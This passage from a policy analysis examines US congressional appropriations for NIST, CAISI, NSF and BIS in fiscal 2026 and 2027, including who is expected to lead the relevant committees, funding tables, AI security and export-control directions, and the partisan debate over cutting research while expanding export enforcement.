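Party control only partly explains the two chambers' funding choices. In fiscal 2021, Democrats controlled the House and Republicans the Senate, and neither chamber's bill adopted most of the administration's proposals. The Senate Republicans' draft provided $31.98 billion for NASA, NSF and the White House science offices, almost $800 million more than the House Democrats' bill, according to the Congressional Research Service (2021).

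The final total that year was $75.5 billion, $155 million above the House bill and $777 million below the Senate draft. The fiscal 2026 total was also closer to the House figure. This is modest evidence that the House does well in bargaining over totals, though the idea of funding the AI Safety Institute came from the Senate.

The size of the allocation probably matters more than the chair or the party. Cartwright had billions more to distribute than Serrano, and in fiscal 2024 Senate Democrats proposed a 14 percent cut, which was too large for any chair to have protected every science programme.

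Even so, funding for NIST's laboratories has been steady. Excluding earmarks, it rose 14 percent under three chairs, from $754 million in fiscal 2020 to $857 million in fiscal 2025, which was less than inflation. It barely reflected the swings in the overall CJS total.

A chair seems to have more influence over the instructions to agencies than over the amounts they receive. Serrano's framework paragraph cost very little and did not need a separate Senate vote, and a chair who lacked his interest in AI standards, or staff who shared it, could easily have left it out. The people in charge also influence which few programmes are spared in a lean year. Under Rogers, export controls have been favoured, though other House Republicans concerned about China might well have made the same choice.

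### Who will lead from January 2027

Democrats won control of both the House and the Senate in November 2026 (Associated Press, *Takeaways*, 2026). Hakeem Jeffries will lead the House majority from January (Solender, *Jeffries creates a kitchen Cabinet of close allies*, 2026). Rogers will therefore lose the chair, although he won re-election. Meng won her seat easily (Campbell, *Mamdani allies Valdez, Avila Chevalier win House seats for New York*, 2026).

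Rosa DeLauro of Connecticut is in line to chair the full committee. Before the election, House Democrats described control of spending as one of their strongest tools against Trump's agenda, according to The Hill's *Democrats want to curb Trump's power with House majority* (2026). DeLauro's committee will set the CJS allocation, so her decisions may affect NIST and NSF as much as the next subcommittee chair's.

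Meng is the obvious candidate for that post. Given her record, the House would probably fund NSF more generously than it did under Rogers. Her plans for CAISI and BIS are harder to predict. Trump will still send the budget requests and sign or veto the bills, so a Democratic House could have to defend NIST against cuts he proposes, as it did under Serrano.

Chris Van Hollen of Maryland is the senior Democrat on the Senate counterpart subcommittee. When he took that position in 2025, he pointed out that NIST is in his state. If he becomes chair, a senator from NIST's home state will lead the Senate's side of negotiations with the House.

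Rogers could stay on as ranking member, in which case he and Meng would swap roles. Both parties announced their current subcommittee rosters in mid-January 2025 and may announce the next ones around the same time in 2027. Until then, Meng's promotion is likely but not certain, because senior members sometimes prefer another subcommittee, and Aderholt spent four years as ranking member without becoming chair of this subcommittee.

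## What NIST, NSF and BIS receive for AI in the 2026 and 2027 bills

The House, the Senate and the Trump administration all want to spend much more on export controls in fiscal 2027, but they disagree about research. The administration asked Congress to cut NSF's budget by more than half, the House bill would cut it by a fifth, and the Senate draft would leave it roughly where it is. CAISI's budget would grow considerably under the president's request and only a little under the House bill.

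None of the fiscal 2027 figures is law yet. The House figures come from *H.R. 8845* (2026), which the House Appropriations Committee reported on 15 May with House Report 119-652. The Senate figures come from a draft released in November.

| $ million | 2026 enacted | 2027 request | 2027 House bill | 2027 Senate draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST, all accounts | 1,847.1 | 854.0 | 1,299.8 | about 1,100 |
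| NIST laboratories | 843.9 | 729.2 | 725.4 | – |
| CAISI | up to 10 | about 27 | up to 15 | – |
| NSF | 8,750.0 | 3,963.2 | 7,000.0 | about 8,800 |
| BIS | 235.0 | 450.0 | 450.0 | 414.2 |

The dashes are there because *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee's summary of the draft, gives only one rounded figure for NIST. It is unclear whether that figure includes earmarks, which made up more than a third of NIST's fiscal 2026 total.

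### NIST: more for CAISI, less for the laboratories

The administration wants NIST to do more work on AI and less on almost everything else. Its request would raise AI spending from $56 million to $73 million and add 34 staff positions, according to the House Science Committee. Quantum research would fall from $90 million to $62 million, and biotechnology from $57 million to $38 million.

Nearly all of the AI increase is for CAISI, but official documents give different totals for the centre's new budget. The House Science Committee's staff put it at $27 million, while Gates and Szakal, who work at NIST, put it at $28 million. Both start from $11 million. The $17.0 million AI increase consists of $16.053 million to expand CAISI and $0.947 million in adjustments to the existing AI budget. Adding only the expansion money to $11 million gives about $27 million, and adding both amounts gives $28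 million. The $27 million figure is probably more accurate, since the adjustments seem to apply to NIST's AI work as a whole.

About $11 million of the new money, separate from the $11 million starting level, would pay for more CAISI evaluations of American and foreign AI systems. Another $5 million would go to researching and publishing evaluations of the most advanced models, and to promoting AI that "protects free speech and American values".

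The House bill provides much less. In its report, the House Appropriations Committee provided "up to $15,000,000" for CAISI. That is 50% more than the fiscal 2026 ceiling, but only $4 million more than what NIST says is CAISI's starting level. The $15 million also has to cover a new grant programme for hardware security and secure location verification in AI chips. Location verification confirms where a chip is, which could help detect chips smuggled into countries that are not allowed to have them. NIST would then turn the programme's findings into voluntary standards.

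The committee set no minimum for the grants, so NIST could keep the programme small. But if NIST spent $4 million on them, CAISI would have no more money for testing models than it has now.

The committee also gave NIST several other AI assignments without separate money:

- Within 180 days of enactment, NIST would have to produce a voluntary framework for securing AI systems throughout their use, covering supply chains, model validation, access controls and continuous monitoring.
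- By the same deadline, it would have to publish guidance on the security risks of open-source models, such as malicious modification and data leakage, after consulting outside groups.
- It would have to develop or identify AI resources for small businesses and review them at least every two years.

The committee encouraged further work on standards for AI agents, which act with some autonomy, and argued that the lack of agreed standards was slowing adoption. It also urged NIST to write more guidance for federal agencies that use AI.

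Six months is a short time for the first of these tasks, because the committee wants a framework based on consensus and Congress gave NIST two years for the earlier AI risk management framework. The House report also sets no minimum for AI research, while the fiscal 2026 statement set one of $55 million. The House report does require that quantum research receive at least its fiscal 2026 level.

NIST would have to do all this with a smaller laboratory budget. The House bill provides $725.4 million for the laboratories, 14 percent less than in fiscal 2026 and $3.8 million less than the president requested. The bill's total for NIST is still $446 million above the request because it adds $274.6 million in earmarks and $175 million for the Manufacturing Extension Partnership, a network of centres that advise small manufacturers, which the administration wants to close.

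As in fiscal 2026, the bill makes the earmarks legally binding and leaves CAISI's share to the report. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that on 25 June the House Science Committee approved a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would write CAISI into law. Obernolte's bill would authorize $20 million a year.

The $20 million is more than the House appropriators' $15 million but less than the president requested. The Obernolte bill would provide no money, but it would make CAISI harder to abolish, because a future commerce secretary could not simply close a centre required by law.

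### NSF: the House proposes $7 billion again

The House proposed $7 billion for NSF in fiscal 2026, and the final law provided $8.75 billion. For fiscal 2027, the House has again proposed $7 billion, compared with a request of just under $4 billion and a Senate draft of about $8.8 billion. Given last year's result, the House figure may not predict the final amount.

NSF estimates that the request would cut the share of competitive proposals it funds from 18 percent to 7 percent, according to the House Science Committee. Money was already limiting good research in April 2021, when NSF's director at the time, Sethuraman Panchanathan, told the CJS subcommittee that the foundation was funding only half of the proposals that deserved support.

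The House bill would cut NSF's combined funding for research and science education by $1.67 billion, or 21 percent, from $8.115 billion in fiscal 2026 to $6.440 billion. The committee describes the main research account as only $736 million below the fiscal 2026 level, because that comparison leaves out the $938 million that science education received in a separate account that year. The committee agreed to move science education into the research account.

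How much of this would fall on AI is unclear. The administration requested $655.2 million for AI across NSF, less than NSF planned to spend in fiscal 2025. The House committee directed NSF to prioritise research that serves national security, including AI and quantum computing, and encouraged it to train more people in AI and study AI's effects on society. The committee attached no overall sum to these directions, so NSF could follow them by spending the requested amount on AI or considerably more.

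Giving AI priority would also not protect related fields. NSF was the largest federal funder of university research in mathematics and statistics in fiscal 2024, and a lot of AI research draws on both. A university could keep its AI grants and still lose some of the people its AI researchers work with.

The House report sets a minimum of $30 million for the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), the amount the administration requested and the same as in fiscal 2026. NAIRR gives researchers access to computing power, data, models, software and training, which academic researchers often cannot afford on the scale that companies can.

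The committee wants the money to take NAIRR "beyond the pilot stage", which seems ambitious when the budget is not growing. It apparently expects the full version to cost more, because it asked NSF to brief it within 90 days of enactment on the resources that version would need and the likely budgets for later years. For comparison, the administration requested $81.5 million for fiscal 2027 to continue building one large computing facility led by the University of Texas at Austin.

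The report also provides between $60 million and $70 million for CyberCorps, a scholarship programme in cybersecurity and AI. The committee encouraged NSF to include AI in the activities the programme pays for.

### BIS: close to double under either bill

BIS had the same $191 million budget in fiscal 2023, 2024 and 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service. For fiscal 2026 the House proposed $303 million, an increase of $112 million. The final law provided $235 million, an increase of $44 million.

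The two chambers are much closer this time. The House bill has $450 million, the amount the administration requested, and the Senate draft has $414.2 million. Even the Senate figure would be a 76 percent increase in one year, and the House figure is four times what BIS received in fiscal 2017, without adjusting for inflation.

In its report, the House committee reserved at least $16 million for improving BIS's computer systems and combining its data, including at least $5 million for commercial datasets and the tools to combine and share them. BIS would match the commercial data with federal export records to establish a chain of custody for controlled goods, prioritizing advanced semiconductors. An export record might show that a chip went to a distributor in a permitted country, but to catch smuggling, BIS also needs to know who had it after that.

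The committee told BIS to work with Customs and Border Protection so that the government's electronic export system would record the full Export Control Classification Number and subparagraph for every controlled item. The number identifies the controls that apply to a product, and the subparagraphs distinguish between more specific items. Without that detail, investigators may have trouble telling shipments of restricted chips from shipments of less sensitive ones.

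The $16 million looks well spent, though it is less than 4 percent of the BIS total. The committee gave little direction on how to spend the rest, apart from supporting more export control officers and inspections abroad.

The committee complained that BIS had made little use of its technical advisory committees, through which companies advise it on proposed and existing controls, while adopting significant new policies. It encouraged BIS to consult them regularly and asked for a progress report within 180 days of enactment. Companies have information BIS needs, such as which technical limits a customer could easily get around. But they also sell the products BIS restricts, so they have a financial interest in where it sets those limits.

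In the same report, the House committee praised the administration's American AI Exports Program and directed the International Trade Administration, which runs it, to include chip manufacturing technology and older types of chips. Yet the committee would cut the export-promotion agency's funding by $142 million while expanding BIS, which restricts exports.

BIS may find it difficult to spend so much money quickly. The House bill would make $180 million of its budget available until spent, but BIS would have to commit the other $270 million within the fiscal year. The Senate draft would apply that one-year limit to about $320 million and make $94 million available until spent. Both one-year sums are larger than BIS's entire fiscal 2026 budget. If Congress finishes the bill in March, BIS will have about six months to hire people and sign contracts on that scale.

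### The argument over the House bill

The House Appropriations Committee approved the 2027 bill on 13 May by 32 votes to 28. Republicans defended it as a way to reduce spending while concentrating on a few national priorities. The majority's summary, *Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill*, emphasises returning agencies to their "core missions" and countering China. On this view, the government has to limit spending somewhere, and keeping advanced chips away from China is a more urgent use of money than more research grants.

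Democrats argued that cutting science would weaken the United States in the same competition. House Appropriations Committee Democrats noted in their summary that NIST's research programmes would lose $119 million.

Both sides want to stay ahead of China, so their disagreement is partly about timing. Export controls can slow a competitor within months, if BIS enforces them well. Research grants take years to produce results, and much of the research is public, so China can use it too. But grants also help train the next generation of American researchers, which export controls cannot do. A lab that closes for lack of grants may not reopen when the budget recovers.

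Congress does not have to choose between funding NSF and funding BIS. The cut to NSF is about eight times the increase for BIS, so the House could have paid for export controls in full and still avoided most of the NSF cut. Its increases for the Marshals Service, the Drug Enforcement Administration and federal prisons total almost $1.2 billion.

The Senate draft, which Republicans also wrote, does fund both. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* gives its total as $81.06 billion. The House total is $3.7 billion lower, and NSF accounts for about half of the difference. The Senate's higher allocation made funding both much easier, and House Republicans could reasonably reply that the Senate avoided the hard choice by spending more.

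### Where the bills stand

The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its CJS draft on 12 November along with four other bills, and had published drafts of all twelve by 16 November. The committee had not yet voted on the CJS text when it came out, and labelled it a draft "in preparation for markup".

NIST, NSF and BIS are operating under a continuing resolution that expires on 11 December 2026. The Senate passed it 90 to 6, according to CBS News' *Senate approves bill to fund government into December* (2026), and the House cleared it on 1 September, according to Roll Call's *Funding extension clears House, avoiding shutdown threat* (2026).

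Another stopgap is likely. *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that neither chamber had finished its work on the twelve bills at the end of November. Mike Rounds, a Republican on the Senate Appropriations Committee, said he had heard nobody talk about finishing them now and expected an extension into February or March. The White House has reportedly suggested 31 March, while some Democrats prefer February.

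If a full-year bill is delayed, NSF would stay near its fiscal 2026 level, which is $1.75 billion more than the House bill would provide. BIS would have to wait for an increase that both chambers support, unless Congress adds an exception. CAISI would also have to wait for most of its expansion, and NIST's 180-day deadlines would not start until the bill became law.

An extension past early January would also leave the decision to the next Congress. Unfinished bills lapse when a Congress ends, so the new Democratic majorities would have to introduce their own CJS bill to replace H.R. 8845. They could still start from the House and Senate figures, which are only $36 million apart on BIS.
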